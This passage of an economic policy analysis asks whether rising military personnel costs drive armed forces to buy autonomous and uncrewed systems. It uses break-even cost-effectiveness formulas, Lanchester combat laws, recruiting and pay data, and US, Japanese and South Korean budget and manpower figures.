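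If the 95 percent estimate applied to the F-16 figure, a drone pilot would cost about $340,000 to train. This is a rough guide, because the estimate compares training courses and RAND's totals may cover more than those courses. At that price, a twelve-year bonus at the maximum rate would cost more than training a successor, so on cost alone the Air Force might let drone pilots leave. It includes them in its 2026 bonus anyway, although their rate may be below the maximum. It seems to value their experience or doubt that it can find enough replacements.

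An autonomous aircraft would reduce training costs further, because there would be no pilot to train and the owner could copy working software from one aircraft to the next. Someone would still have to develop the software, and mechanics would still need training.

The Air Force did not fill its drone units even though training was cheap. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) found that it had employed fewer drone crew than authorised since fiscal 2016. Air Force Times' *Air Force doesn't have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says* (2020) reported that it had 1,320 drone pilots for 1,652 authorised posts in fiscal 2019, which left 20 percent of the posts empty in September 2019. The figure was 28 percent for sensor operators, who work the cameras and other sensors. The 2026 bonus suggests that keeping drone pilots is still a concern, but it does not show how many posts are empty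 now.

Recruiting explains only part of the gap. From 2015 to 2019 the Air Force met 95 percent of its intake target for drone pilots and 88 percent for sensor operators, so the vacancies probably also reflect people leaving and a growing workload. The number of drone patrols the service could keep in the air around the clock rose from 33 in 2008 to 60 in 2015. The Air Force also narrowed its choice of pilots by requiring them to be officers, while the Army let enlisted soldiers fly similar aircraft. In 2017, under orders from Congress, the Air Force began training enlisted pilots for the large RQ-4. When CSIS published its brief, the Air Force had not announced plans to do the same for the MQ-9, where most of the vacancies were.

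### Cost and scarcity

A shortage of people can make a buyer accept a machine that high personnel costs alone would not justify. Suppose a machine does 60 percent of a guard's job and costs as much as the guard. The machine is a bad purchase if the army can hire a guard. But if nobody will take the post, the machine may be worth buying even at a higher price than the guard's pay, because otherwise none of the job would get done. The most it is worth paying then depends on the value of the work the machine does, rather than on the guard's pay and pension.

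Officials can therefore accept a poor machine without caring about lifetime costs. One way to tell whether a buyer is worried about cost or scarcity is to ask whether cheaper soldiers or more volunteers would make them lose interest in the machine.

In a volunteer force the two motives overlap. The Congressional Research Service cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that real compensation per American service member in the 2026 budget was 4.1 times its 1970 level. The United States still drafted men in 1970, so part of that growth probably comes from relying on volunteers.

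### The price of another recruit

*The Fourteenth Quadrennial Review of Military Compensation* (Department of Defense, 2025) gives the best evidence on how military pay compares with civilian pay. It set basic pay, housing and food allowances, and the allowances' tax advantage against the earnings of civilians of similar education and experience. Using 2021 data, it put enlisted pay at the 83rd percentile of those civilians' earnings and officer pay at the 76th, both above the department's benchmark of the 70th.

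The Army nevertheless missed its recruiting goals by about a quarter in both 2022 and 2023, and the Navy and Air Force also fell short in 2023. Closing the 2023 gap across the three services through pay alone would have required a raise of about 22 percent for junior members. The review's analysts considered this a poor use of money, because a general raise also goes to everyone who would have joined or stayed without it. They called basic pay "a blunt and costly instrument" and compared it with two narrower ones. The table shows what the Army would have to spend each year to gain 4,956 more high-quality recruits, meaning people with a high school diploma and above-average test scores.

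| Method | Cost per year | Cost per extra recruit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raising junior pay, as House appropriators proposed | $1.42 billion | $287,000 |
| Enlistment bonuses | $427 million | $86,000 |
| More recruiters | $240 million | $48,000 |

The comparison slightly understates the benefit of the pay raise, which the analysts also expected to increase Army retention by 19.6 percent. They gave this little weight because the services were already keeping enough people. RAND economists add in the second volume of the Department of Defense review that a raise is permanent and also increases pension charges. A service that responds to a recruiting shortage with a general raise therefore pays more for all its existing soldiers.

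Congress gave junior enlisted members a 14.5 percent raise in 2025. Officials said it lifted average enlisted pay to the 88th percentile, according to *Troop Pay Is Competitive with Civilian Workers, Pentagon Finds in Quadrennial Review* (2025). The budget office estimated that an earlier House proposal would have cost $24.4 billion over five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA*. For 2027, the administration wants raises of 5 to 7 percent depending on rank, at a cost of $5.8 billion, while the Senate Armed Services Committee would give only the automatic 3.6 percent. Lopez (2026) reported in *Service member compensation more competitive than many realize, War Department says* that in August 2026 the department was also telling members and potential recruits that their compensation was better than they realised.

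By then the general recruiting crisis had eased. All the services except the Navy met their goals in fiscal 2024, and the Navy signed up enough people but lacked room to train them all. The department announced that every service had met its active-duty goal in fiscal 2025. The remaining gaps are more specialised. Defense One (2026) reported in July that the Space Force had filled 13,500 of the 18,000 posts it said it needed in 2025, with shortages in cyber, intelligence, support and enlisted roles. Such gaps can arise from a lack of money for posts as well as a lack of applicants.

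These figures allow a rough comparison of bonuses with automation. The review's analysts expect an Army enlisted recruit to serve for about four and a half years on average. Spread over that time, attracting an extra recruit costs about $19,000 a year through bonuses, or $11,000 through additional recruiters' time. The sergeant in the earlier example costs the Army's own account $102,000 a year, so paying a bonus to fill the post adds less than a fifth. A machine that did the sergeant's job equally well would save money only if it cost less than about $121,000 a year, including purchase, upkeep and the people who run it. For a private, who earns less, the limit is lower.

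So for ordinary recruits, bonuses and recruiters cost less than all but quite inexpensive machines. The Army can also offer bonuses and add recruiters now, instead of waiting years for a development programme. But the estimates are for a 12 percent increase in high-quality recruits, and a larger increase would probably cost more per recruit. Recruiting is also getting harder. A recruiter signed up about ten people a year between 2018 and 2023, compared with 23 in the late 1980s, and the share of young people inclined to enlist fell from 18 to 11 percent over the same period. The services can also get more for their money by spending it on something other than pay. The analysts estimated that free child care for all military families would raise enlisted retention by 5 to 14 percent in the occupations they studied.

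### Japan and South Korea

Money is less likely to solve the problem where the number of young people is falling quickly. Japan's all-volunteer Self-Defense Forces recruited just under 10,000 people in fiscal 2023, against a target of about 19,600. The government has since raised many allowances, but it is also trying to reduce the number of people the forces need.

Japan's defence ministry gives several reasons for wanting uncrewed systems besides the shortage of recruits. Its National Defense Strategy of December 2022 says that uncrewed equipment is often relatively cheap, reduces loss of life and can operate continuously for long periods. The ministry's plans from the same month link labour-saving equipment to the shrinking population and replace the army's attack and observation helicopters with drones. The navy's Mogami-class frigates are more automated than older Japanese destroyers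 and sail with about 90 people, around half as many. Most of the drones Japan is buying will still have human operators.

South Korea has the sharper shortage. In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing a defence ministry document, that the country's forces had shrunk by 20 percent in six years to 450,000, about 50,000 fewer than the ministry thought it needed. The number of 20-year-old men fell by 30 percent between 2019 and 2025, to 230,000. In its Defence Innovation 4.0 plan of 2023, the ministry proposed using artificial intelligence to combine crewed and uncrewed units. It gave as reasons the falling number of conscripts, North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles, and advances in technology.

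South Korea also helps to separate the effect of a shortage of soldiers from the effect of their lifetime cost, because most of its men serve as conscripts. Army conscripts serve for 18 months and earn no military pension. Their pay has risen steeply, but a conscript sergeant still received only 1.5 million won a month in 2025, a little over $1,000. Replacing a conscript with a machine therefore saves the government very little in lifetime costs, but the ministry still wants the machines. Larger bonuses might persuade more conscripts to stay on as professionals, but would not increase the number of 20-year-olds.

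## How much worse a cheaper machine can be and still be chosen

A machine that does a job worse than a person can still be the better buy if it is cheap enough. AFCEA quotes an interviewee on drone warfare, Evans, who argues that a weapon can be good enough if it is "60% as good but at 10% of the cost". How much worse the machine can be depends on what the person costs, and therefore on how much of that person's lifetime cost the buyer counts.

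### The break-even rule

Let E stand for effectiveness, the amount of work done in a year, in a unit such as kilometres of fence patrolled. Let C stand for yearly cost. The machine gives better value when it does more work per dollar:

machine's E ÷ machine's C > person's E ÷ person's C

Rearranging the terms puts performance on one side and cost on the other:

machine's E ÷ person's E > machine's C ÷ person's C

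The right-hand side is the break-even performance, the share of human performance at which the cheaper machine gives the same value for money as a person.

Suppose a machine would replace the Army sergeant from the earlier calculation, who costs between $102,000 and $215,000 a year. The machine costs $80,000 a year, including purchase, repairs and operators.

| Costs that the buyer counts | Sergeant's yearly cost | Break-even performance |
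| --- | --- | --- |
| Army's own account | $102,000 | 78% |
| Defence department | $125,000 | 64% |
| Whole government | $215,000 | 37% |

A buyer who counts more of a person's lifetime cost can accept a worse machine. A machine that did 60 percent of the sergeant's work would be good value for the government as a whole but poor value for the Army.

At exactly 37 percent, replacing one sergeant takes about 2.7 machines, which together cost $215,000. The rule therefore holds only if the Army can buy several machines for each person and their work can be added together.

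Analysts call this kind of comparison cost-effectiveness analysis. Cost-benefit analysis also puts a dollar value on the benefits, which is hard to do for benefits such as surveillance. In *A Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of C-12 Variant Airborne ISR Capabilities*, Moreau (2022) compared two surveillance aircraft, the small, remotely piloted RQ-21A, which the US Marine Corps bought, and the Air Force's crewed MC-12W. Moreau, a Marine Corps major, scored each aircraft from 0 to 1 on six attributes, including payload, range and the ability to operate from ships, and took a weighted average of the scores.

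The RQ-21A scored 0.721 for effectiveness and cost $18,223 per flight hour, while the MC-12W scored 0.497 and cost $6,079. The remotely piloted RQ-21A was about 1.45 times as effective but cost three times as much, so the crewed MC-12W gave roughly twice the effectiveness per dollar. This is the reverse of what the strong claim predicts, because the aircraft with nobody aboard was better and more expensive. It didn't save much on people either, since military personnel accounted for 52 percent of the RQ-21A programme's cost, against 8 percent for the MC-12W.

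The result depends heavily on which costs the analyst includes. The Marines flew each RQ-21A system for an average of only 59 hours a year in the programme's mature period, so each hour carried a large share of the fixed costs. The hourly rates that the defence department charges other agencies probably exclude those fixed costs. In 2021 dollars, they are $4,450 for the RQ-21A and $4,312 for the MC-12W, and at those rates the remotely piloted aircraft comes out ahead. The result also depends on the weights, which Moreau chose by personal judgement. Working from ships and fitting into military transport received 40 percent of the total weight, and the crewed aircraft scored zero on both. Without those two attributes, the crewed aircraft would lead by 0.83 to 0.53.

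### Adding expected harm

So far the rule treats a bad machine as one that does less work. A machine may also injure people or destroy property, and its cost should then include the expected harm:

expected harm = extra yearly chance of an accident × cost of the accident

The formula should include only the machine's extra chance of an accident, because people cause accidents too. If the machine has an extra 0.5 percent chance each year of a $20 million accident, the expected harm is $100,000 a year, which raises its yearly cost from $80,000 to $180,000. To break even against a sergeant who costs $215,000 a year, it would then have to perform about 84 percent as well as the sergeant, up from 37 percent. If the comparison uses the Army's own account instead, the machine would have to do 76 percent more work than the sergeant.

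Moreau's study has no term for accidents. It uses the department's five standard categories of operating cost (manpower, unit operations, maintenance, sustaining support and system improvements), and none of its six effectiveness attributes concerns accidents. Valerdi and Ryan (2016), in *Costing for the Future*, argued that existing cost models did not suit unmanned autonomous systems because their designers had calibrated them on other kinds of equipment. They proposed combining five models, for hardware, software, engineering and management, performance, and weight, but did not include one for accidents.

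Analysts can have innocent reasons for this omission. Rare accidents are hard to measure before a machine enters service. To be 95 percent confident that a machine's yearly chance of an accident is below 0.5 percent, testers would need about 600 machine-years without an accident, such as 100 machines running for six years. Pricing an accident may also mean pricing a life, which many analysts are unwilling to do.

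A less innocent reason for choosing a worse machine is that the buyer often doesn't pay for the harm it does. If an accident destroys an Army vehicle, the Army has to replace it. If an accident kills civilians abroad, most of the loss falls on their families. The US government lets people sue it for many kinds of negligence, but not over combat activities during war. Harm to an ally's troops may damage relations with that ally, but it won't affect the budget of the office that bought the machine.

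Suppose $2 million of the $20 million accident is damage to the Army's equipment and the rest is harm to other people. The Army would then add only $10,000 a year to the machine's cost, for the damage to its equipment. An analyst who counted the sergeant at the full $215,000 but included only the Army's share of the harm would accept a machine at 42 percent of human performance, half the standard that the full harm requires. Counting lifetime personnel costs more fully can therefore lead to a worse choice if the analyst does not count harm as fully.

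An Army buyer who ignores both veterans' benefits and accidents makes two mistakes that partly cancel out. That buyer's threshold is 78 percent, but counting all costs raises it to 84 percent, so the Army would buy a machine at 80 percent, at a slight loss to society. If the extra chance of an accident were half as large, the threshold with all costs counted would be 60 percent, and the Army would be rejecting machines worth buying. Without an estimate of the accident risk, nobody can tell whether the Army's standard is too strict or too lax.

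### The value of a soldier's life

The same reasoning favours the machine when it takes a soldier out of danger. Economists put a price on small changes in risk using the value of a statistical life. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American regulators use values around that figure or somewhat higher. Moreau cites two 2015 studies, by Kniesner and colleagues and by Rohlfs and colleagues, as examples of research that prices lives this way.

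If a soldier's life is valued at $10 million, a post with a 2 percent annual risk of death carries an expected loss of $200,000 a year. Adding that to the $215,000 lowers the break-even performance from 37 to 19 percent.

A government may replace soldiers in dangerous jobs with inferior machines solely to keep the soldiers safe. Suppose a conscript costs the government $20,000 a year. On cost alone, the $80,000 machine would have to do four times the conscript's work. Adding the $200,000 for risk to the conscript's cost lowers the threshold to 36 percent of the conscript's work, almost the same as for the fully costed sergeant.

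However, a poor machine can move the danger to somebody else. A mine-clearing robot that misses more mines than engineers do protects the engineers but endangers everyone who later drives down the road. The figure of $10 million per death should apply to those people too, whether they are soldiers or civilians, so the $20 million accident is equivalent to two deaths.

### Numbers against quality

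Some military writers argue for large numbers of weaker machines without mentioning pay. Their argument draws on equations for battle losses that Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published during the First World War. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) derives the equations in a few lines.

Suppose M machines fight P people and every unit can aim at any enemy unit. Each machine destroys m people per hour and each person destroys p machines per hour, so:

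people lost per hour = m × M

machines lost per hour = p × P

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that m × M² − p × P² stays constant throughout the battle. If that difference starts positive, the machines cannot reach zero first, so they win. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is called the square law. In MacKay's example, an army with twice as many units beats one whose units are three times as effective, because two squared is more than three.

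For the price of one sergeant at $215,000, a military can field about 2.7 machines at $80,000 each. Squaring 2.7 gives roughly 7.2, so the two forces are equal if each machine has about 14 percent of a person's individual quality, which includes how hard the unit is to destroy. A machine that hits its opponents 37 percent as often as a person does and is 2.7 times as easy to destroy would just meet that threshold.

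Lanchester's linear law applies to hand-to-hand combat and to unaimed fire into an area. Under this law, strength is effectiveness multiplied by numbers, not by their square, and the threshold is the same 37 percent as under the ordinary rule. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out that a small increase in numbers can easily make up for a lack of skill under the square law, but not under the linear law.

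| Sergeant's yearly cost | Quality needed, linear law | Quality needed, square law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $102,000 | 78% | 62% |
| $125,000 | 64% | 41% |
| $215,000 | 37% | 14% |
| $215,000, with $100,000 of expected harm per machine | 84% | 70% |

Analysts in the United States and China have used the square law to argue for cheap autonomous machines. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report by Burdette and six co-authors (2026), recommends that the US military look for ways to exploit mass with AI. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the report's example, in which 950 simple drones beat 300 autonomous fighters that can each destroy nine opponents for every loss. The drones outnumber the fighters by 3.2 to 1, and the square of that ratio, just over ten, exceeds the fighters'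 nine-to-one advantage.

The RAND report estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58. Under the square law, robots bought for the same total price could match the J-20s even if each had less than 5 percent of a J-20's quality. Besides saving on pilot training, the owner can keep autonomous aircraft in storage for years and doesn't have to buy a cockpit and life support, which add to a crewed aircraft's price whatever the pilot earns.

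Writers in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, made a similar case in March 2026, according to *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026). They wanted large swarms of cheap drones to take over some of the work of expensive precision weapons, provided China could control costs, mass-produce the drones and keep supplying them to units. They also thought people would remain critical for command and planning.

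### When numbers do not make up for quality

The 14 percent figure relies on strong assumptions. The square law describes one continuous fight in which all units on each side can engage. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that the basic equations also assume that the two forces are isolated and receive no reinforcements. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* adds that concentrating more units stops helping once they no longer have room to move and fire.

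A smaller but better force can try to break these assumptions. In MacKay's example, it loses if it meets the whole larger army at once, but if it can fight each half separately, it wins both fights and still has nearly 60 percent of its units. Cheap machines that arrive a few at a time, or that cannot all communicate, give the enemy this opportunity. MacKay also shows that when a few very effective units face many weak ones, the early fighting can follow the linear law, because each good unit always has a target within reach but the weak units cannot all attack at once.

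The historical evidence for the square law is weak. Researchers have fitted the equations to Second World War battles such as Kursk and the Ardennes, and MacKay judges that the fit is not very good. That may be partly because well-recorded battles usually consist of many small engagements. A more general version of the model raises each side's numbers to whatever power best fits the data. The square law uses a power of two and the linear law a power of one. MacKay reports Hartley's analysis of a range of battles, which implies a power of about 0.7. With that value, numbers would count for even less than under the linear law, and the $80,000 machine would need about 50 percent of a person's quality.

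The best-fitting values vary greatly between battles, so 50 percent is not a reliable forecast either. All of these battles were also between human armies. *Modeling drone swarms with a PDE extension of Lanchester's laws* (Randow, Allaire and Mastroberardino, 2026) extends the equations to a swarm crossing a battlefield against layered defences, which the original model leaves out.

Copies of a machine also share their faults. Suppose each of 100 machines has a 10 percent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten machines will fail and the other 90 will keep working. If all the failures come from the same software error, there is a 10 percent chance that all 100 will fail at once, and an enemy who finds the error can choose the day. The average performance is the same in both cases, so the break-even rule gives the same answer, even though only the second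 force can lose all its machines in a day.

Small Wars Journal's *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) gives a sense of how much shared conditions matter. It uses illustrative estimates to compare first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a video link, with loitering munitions, more expensive weapons that can wait in the air for a target. Against well-defended armoured vehicles, 19 percent of FPV attacks succeed on average, compared with 47 percent for loitering munitions. If every attack were independent, most campaigns of 1,000 FPV attacks would produce about 174 to 206 successes. When the model varies the success rate between campaigns, a poor campaign produces about 140 successes and a good one about 244.

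Even so, FPV drones cost far less overall. In the model, an FPV drone costs about €1,000 and a loitering munition €35,000. To be fairly sure of disabling 450 vehicles, planners would need about 3,200 FPV drones for €3.2 million, or about 1,000 loitering munitions for €35.8 million. These totals leave out pilots and transport, but FPV drones would remain cheaper unless those costs added about €15,000 to each attack, whichever weapon was used.

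But money may not be the constraint. Each FPV drone typically needs its own skilled pilot, and a marine unit on a remote island may have neither enough pilots nor any way to bring in 3,200 drones. *Small Wars Journal* concludes that such a unit would prefer the better weapon despite its price, while a force with secure supply lines could rely on large numbers of cheaper ones, as Ukraine does.

### Where the rule does not apply

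Some tasks have a minimum standard, and a machine that falls below it is useless for them at any price. The Marine Corps required its surveillance aircraft to operate from ships. The MC-12W cannot do that, so its low cost per hour did not matter for missions that had to start at sea. A weighted score hides this, because a high mark for payload can make up for a zero on an essential requirement.

In other cases, each added machine helps less than the one before. If a crew stops 95 percent of incoming missiles and a machine stops 60 percent, the machine performs at 63 percent of the human level, well above the 37 percent threshold. By the simple rule, 1.6 machines equal one crew. But if each machine independently gets one chance at every missile, two stop 84 percent and three stop 93.6 percent, so it takes four to match the crew. Four machines at $80,000 each cost $320,000 a year, more than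 the crew's $215,000. If the machines tend to miss the same missiles, four may not be enough.

Other tasks cannot be divided among machines. If an autopilot lands safely half as often as a human pilot, adding a second copy does not make it adequate. Work such as watching a long fence is much easier to divide, because each extra machine covers another stretch.

The rule also fails when the expected savings don't occur. Suppose that half of the sergeant's $215,000 is fixed cost that continues after the machine arrives. The machine's price must then be weighed against the $107,500 that the government actually saves, which raises the threshold from 37 to 74 percent. If the government saves less than 37 percent of the sergeant's cost, even a machine that performs as well as the sergeant loses money. If the Army moves the sergeant to another job, it may gain useful work there, but it frees no money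 to pay for the machine.

### So-so automation

Economists who study automation have a related concern about civilian jobs. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by Acemoglu and Restrepo, describes how machines displace people from some tasks but can also raise productivity, and the resulting growth creates demand for labour in other tasks. New tasks for people can add to that demand. "So-so" technologies displace workers without raising productivity much, so they create little new demand for labour to offset the lost jobs. In an MIT Sloan article, Acemoglu gives the example of Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant, which led to delays and malfunctions and which Elon Musk later called a mistake.

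Even a machine that works perfectly is so-so if it costs almost as much as the person it replaces, whereas a robot that does half the work for a tenth of the price raises productivity a great deal. So-so machines perform just above the break-even threshold. If the $80,000 machine reaches 40 percent of the sergeant's performance, the government needs two and a half of them, at $200,000 a year, and saves only $15,000. A small error in the estimate of performance or repair costs would turn that saving into a loss.

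If the idea holds for armed forces, some purchases will cut posts while adding little capability and saving little money. Such purchases are most likely when the buyer sees a higher price for labour than society pays. Army buyers see a lower price, which should lead them to automate too little, but ignoring harm to other people would lead them to automate too much. A poor military machine may also stay in use longer than a poor factory robot. Tesla soon noticed that it was not producing enough cars, but an army at peace may not learn how well a machine fights until a war begins.

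Acemoglu and Restrepo tested their framework on American industry data. They attributed slower employment growth over three decades to faster displacement of workers, especially in manufacturing, together with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. This is consistent with many technologies being so-so, but it does not show which ones were. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a research review, describes another of their studies, which found that industrial robots reduced employment in the United States between 1990 and 2007 but raised productivity. Neither result concerns soldiers, whose output has no market price.

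### Substituting equipment for soldiers

For decades, defence analysts have expected high labour costs to lead militaries to use more equipment. Cooper and Rostker (1974), in *Military Manpower in a Changing Environment*, included this among their options after the United States ended the draft. CSBA's *Corporate Downsizing Comes To The Pentagon* later predicted that the Pentagon would respond to its labour costs as General Motors had, and replace soldiers with new weapons.

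Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in equipment per person when people become 1 percent more expensive relative to equipment. An elasticity of zero means that a force needs people and equipment in fixed proportions, whatever they cost. *Capital-Labour Substitution in UK Armed Forces* (MacDonald, 2006) estimated the elasticity for Britain, using data on military wages that an earlier study by Ridge and Smith lacked and allowing for a break at the end of the Cold War. The elasticity was probably positive but small, much lower than previous estimates.

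Work and Brimley calculated that real compensation per American service member rose 57 percent from 2001 to 2012. If equipment prices had only kept pace with inflation, that rise would have increased equipment per person by about 9 percent with a small elasticity of 0.2, and by 57 percent with an elasticity of 1.

MacDonald's estimate is the most direct test of whether personnel costs change how armed forces combine people and equipment, and it suggests a weak effect. The estimate is twenty years old and covers a period when machines could take over far fewer military tasks, so the elasticity may be higher now. It also measures how much equipment a force uses, not how well it performs. Giving each soldier a better radio or a better-armoured vehicle counts as more equipment per person, even if the force has fielded no machine that does a soldier's job worse than a soldier does.

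## Whether spending on autonomy follows personnel costs

MacDonald's British estimate suggests that armed forces buy only a little more equipment when people become more expensive. American budgets allow a cruder test, but they extend to the 2027 request. If personnel costs lead armed forces to buy autonomous systems, spending on those systems should rise when the cost of a service member rises. End strength, the number of service members that Congress authorises for the end of a fiscal year, should fall where the systems are fielded, and the officials who request the money should say that they expect to save on personnel.

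### Fifty years of compensation

CBO's *Military Compensation* (December 2023) divides the defence department's spending on pay, benefits and deferred compensation by the number of full-time members. Adjusted for inflation, this cost per member grew slowly from the end of the draft in 1973 to the mid-1990s, then rose by 70 percent between 1999 and 2011. If it had grown only as fast as compensation for the department's civilian employees, it would have risen by 29 percent. It levelled off around 2010 and fell slightly between 2013 and 2021, when Congress capped federal spending.

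Most of the fast growth came from decisions by Congress, which reformed the pay table from 2000, gave older retirees extra health coverage in 2002 and raised the housing allowance in 2005 to cover all housing costs. CBO's *Costs of Military Pay* (2012) attributes the growth in the personnel account mainly to pay raises above inflation.

CBO later estimated that compensation per member in the 2026 budget was 4.1 times its 1970 level. The atlas shows a smaller increase, with the 2024 request 184 percent above the 1973 level, or about 2.8 times as high, probably mostly because it starts three years later. If CBO kept the same method and little changed between 2024 and 2026, the cost per member rose by roughly 40 percent between 1970 and 1973. The government was raising pay to attract volunteers in those years, and there were hardly any autonomous systems for the services to buy in response.

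The table sets these changes beside what the United States was doing with uncrewed systems. The right-hand column mixes patrols with dollars, and the dollar figures cover different things, so it gives only a rough idea of the timing.

| Period | Compensation per member, after inflation | Uncrewed and autonomous systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1999–2011 | Up 70 percent | Air Force could keep 33 drone patrols in the air by 2008 |
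| 2010–2021 | Level, then slightly down | 60 patrols by 2015 |
| 2025–2026 | 4.1 times the 1970 level in the 2026 budget | About $16 billion for low-cost weapons in a 2025 law |
| 2027 request | Basic pay to rise by 5 to 7 percent | $53.6 billion for drones, defences against them and related work |

The patrols are remotely piloted, and their number grew both while compensation was rising fast and after that fast growth ended. Large spending on autonomy began about fifteen years after the fast growth ended. The timing alone is evidence against the claim that spending on autonomy follows personnel costs.

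Defenders of the personnel-cost explanation could reply that buyers respond to how expensive people are, whether or not the cost is still rising. Weapons also take years to develop, and machines have become cheaper. In December 2025 the Army announced a $1 billion plan to buy about 340,000 small drones, or roughly $2,900 each. If drone prices fall while a soldier's pay stays flat, the soldier becomes more expensive relative to the drone. This is a reasonable argument, but cheaper machines would then explain why the Army is buying now, since personnel costs had already been high for decades.

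The timing seems to fit the claim better if personnel costs include veterans' benefits. CBO calculates that VA's budget roughly tripled after inflation between 1999 and the 2024 request. By then, VA was paying $321 billion of the $551 billion that the government spent on military compensation. The government's total cost therefore kept rising through the 2010s, while the defence department's cost per member did not, but the officials who buy drones do not pay VA's share of that total.

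### The autonomy requests for 2026 and 2027

The 2027 request includes $53.6 billion for the Drone Dominance initiative, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). Less than a third of that, $16.9 billion, would buy uncrewed systems. Another $14.4 billion would go to defending against drones, $13.5 billion to contested logistics (moving supplies under attack), $4.5 billion to software and other work to make machines operate together, and $4.3 billion to "institutional systems and personnel."

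The growth from the previous year is very large but hard to measure. According to a headline on Feedbagel, a news aggregator, the request for drone and autonomous warfare programmes is about $55 billion, up from $225 million. That would be a rise of more than 240 times, but the comparison is almost certainly not like for like. The smaller figure probably covers one narrow budget line. CBO's *DoD's 2026 Budget Request and Plan for Funding* (2026) records about $16 billion for "scaling low-cost weapons into production" in the 2025 reconciliation act, of which the department planned to use about $5 billion in 2026. That category is broader than autonomy, but it makes a starting point of $225 million implausible.

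Much of the administration's plan depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. The White House asked for $1.15 trillion in regular defence spending and another $350 billion through reconciliation. In October 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told an Army conference that the Pentagon was seeking a one-time investment of roughly $50 billion in autonomous and robotic systems through reconciliation. That $50 billion may overlap with the $53.6 billion, so adding the two could count the same money twice.

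Congress had passed almost none of this by late November:

- In July the House passed its defence policy bill by 216 votes to 212, as Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, reported. The bill authorises spending but does not provide the money.
- House Republicans proposed a reconciliation package in July with $60 billion for defence instead of $350 billion. The Senate did not vote on a budget resolution for it before the November midterms, according to Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*.
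- Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quotes Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, as saying that a $350 billion bill is "not going to happen".
- Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was out of time for reconciliation and expected a final total closer to $1 trillion, according to Beinart (2026), in *Coons*.

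Senate appropriators have moved part of the plan into the regular budget. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. That includes an extra $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group ("Working Group" in the summary), the Pentagon organisation meant to expand the use of these weapons. The $6.2 billion is about an eighth of what Drone Dominance was supposed to get, although the bill may fund other drones under different headings.

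In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee objects to one-off funding, arguing that manufacturers will not invest in new production based on it. The committee adds that the department had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it.

### The personnel request

The administration wants to spend more on people as well. The Department of War's *Military Personnel Programs (M-1)* (2026) puts the cost of military personnel at $185.5 billion in 2025, $196.9 billion in 2026 and $205.1 billion in the 2027 request. The proposed pay rise is 7 percent for ranks up to sergeant, 6 percent for more senior enlisted members and junior officers, and 5 percent for everyone above them. The House committees support this proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service. The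 Senate bill instead has the automatic 3.6 percent rise and $202.9 billion for pay and benefits.

All of the $205.1 billion is in the regular budget request, whereas Hegseth's $50 billion depends on a special law. An administration that meant to pay for machines out of salaries would instead cut the regular personnel accounts and move the money into regular purchases, which would not need a special law.

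The longer forecasts show no saving either. CBO projects that the personnel accounts will grow from $195 billion in the 2026 request to $202 billion in 2030 and $223 billion in 2040, after adjusting for inflation. The projection predates the department's plan for 2027 to 2031, so it doesn't reflect any cuts in that plan. But the plans it was based on evidently did not include any reduction in personnel costs from the use of machines within fifteen years.

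### End strength

The number of people the department paid fell by about 450,000 between 1994 and 2014. According to Cancian (2015), in *The Impact of Rising Compensation Costs on Force Structure*, it paid 1,610,000 active-duty members and 998,000 members of the National Guard and reserves in 1994, and 1,324,000 and 833,700 in 2014. After inflation, it spent slightly more on the smaller force. Procurement spending per member rose over the same period from $37,000 to $71,000 a year in 2014 dollars.

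This looks like the swap of people for equipment that the claim predicts, but starting from 1994 exaggerates it. The United States was shrinking its forces in the early 1990s because the Cold War had ended, and the smaller headcount alone would have raised procurement per member by about a fifth even if the department had bought no more than before. Procurement was also unusually low that decade, so almost any later year would look high beside 1994. Most of the equipment was also crewed rather than autonomous.

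Since then the force has stopped shrinking. Despite twelve years of drone purchases, the 2027 request is for about 1.34 million active-duty members, 1 percent more than in 2014.

The pay figures support the same conclusion. Pay raises start in January, three months into the fiscal year, so part of each raise shows up in the following year's budget. If a sergeant's pay rate was 100 before the 3.8 percent raise of January 2026, it averages 102.9 over fiscal 2026 and would average 109.3 over fiscal 2027 with another 7 percent raise in January 2027. That is an increase of 6.2 percent, and senior enlisted ranks would get less. But the Army's request for enlisted basic pay rises by 8.3 percent and the Navy's by 9.8 percent. Pay raises therefore leave an increase of at least 2 percent in the Army and 3 percent in the Navy unexplained, so the services must be planning for more people, more senior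 people, or both.

The Space Force is especially hard to reconcile with the claim. It does most of its work through uncrewed satellites, yet its personnel request rises by 19 percent in one year.

Machines may still have held numbers down. Without drones, the Air Force might have asked for more aircrew, and end strength would then have risen further, though nobody can observe that alternative. But the totals show that the United States is not currently replacing active-duty personnel with autonomous systems in numbers large enough to change end strength. The machines also create new posts. Adam Telle, the acting Army secretary, told the October conference about a warrant officer speciality for people who will teach soldiers to use robots. By Oliverio's account, Telle also described plans to use autonomous ground vehicles, weapons and transport in combat, so the Army will probably need more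 of these instructors.

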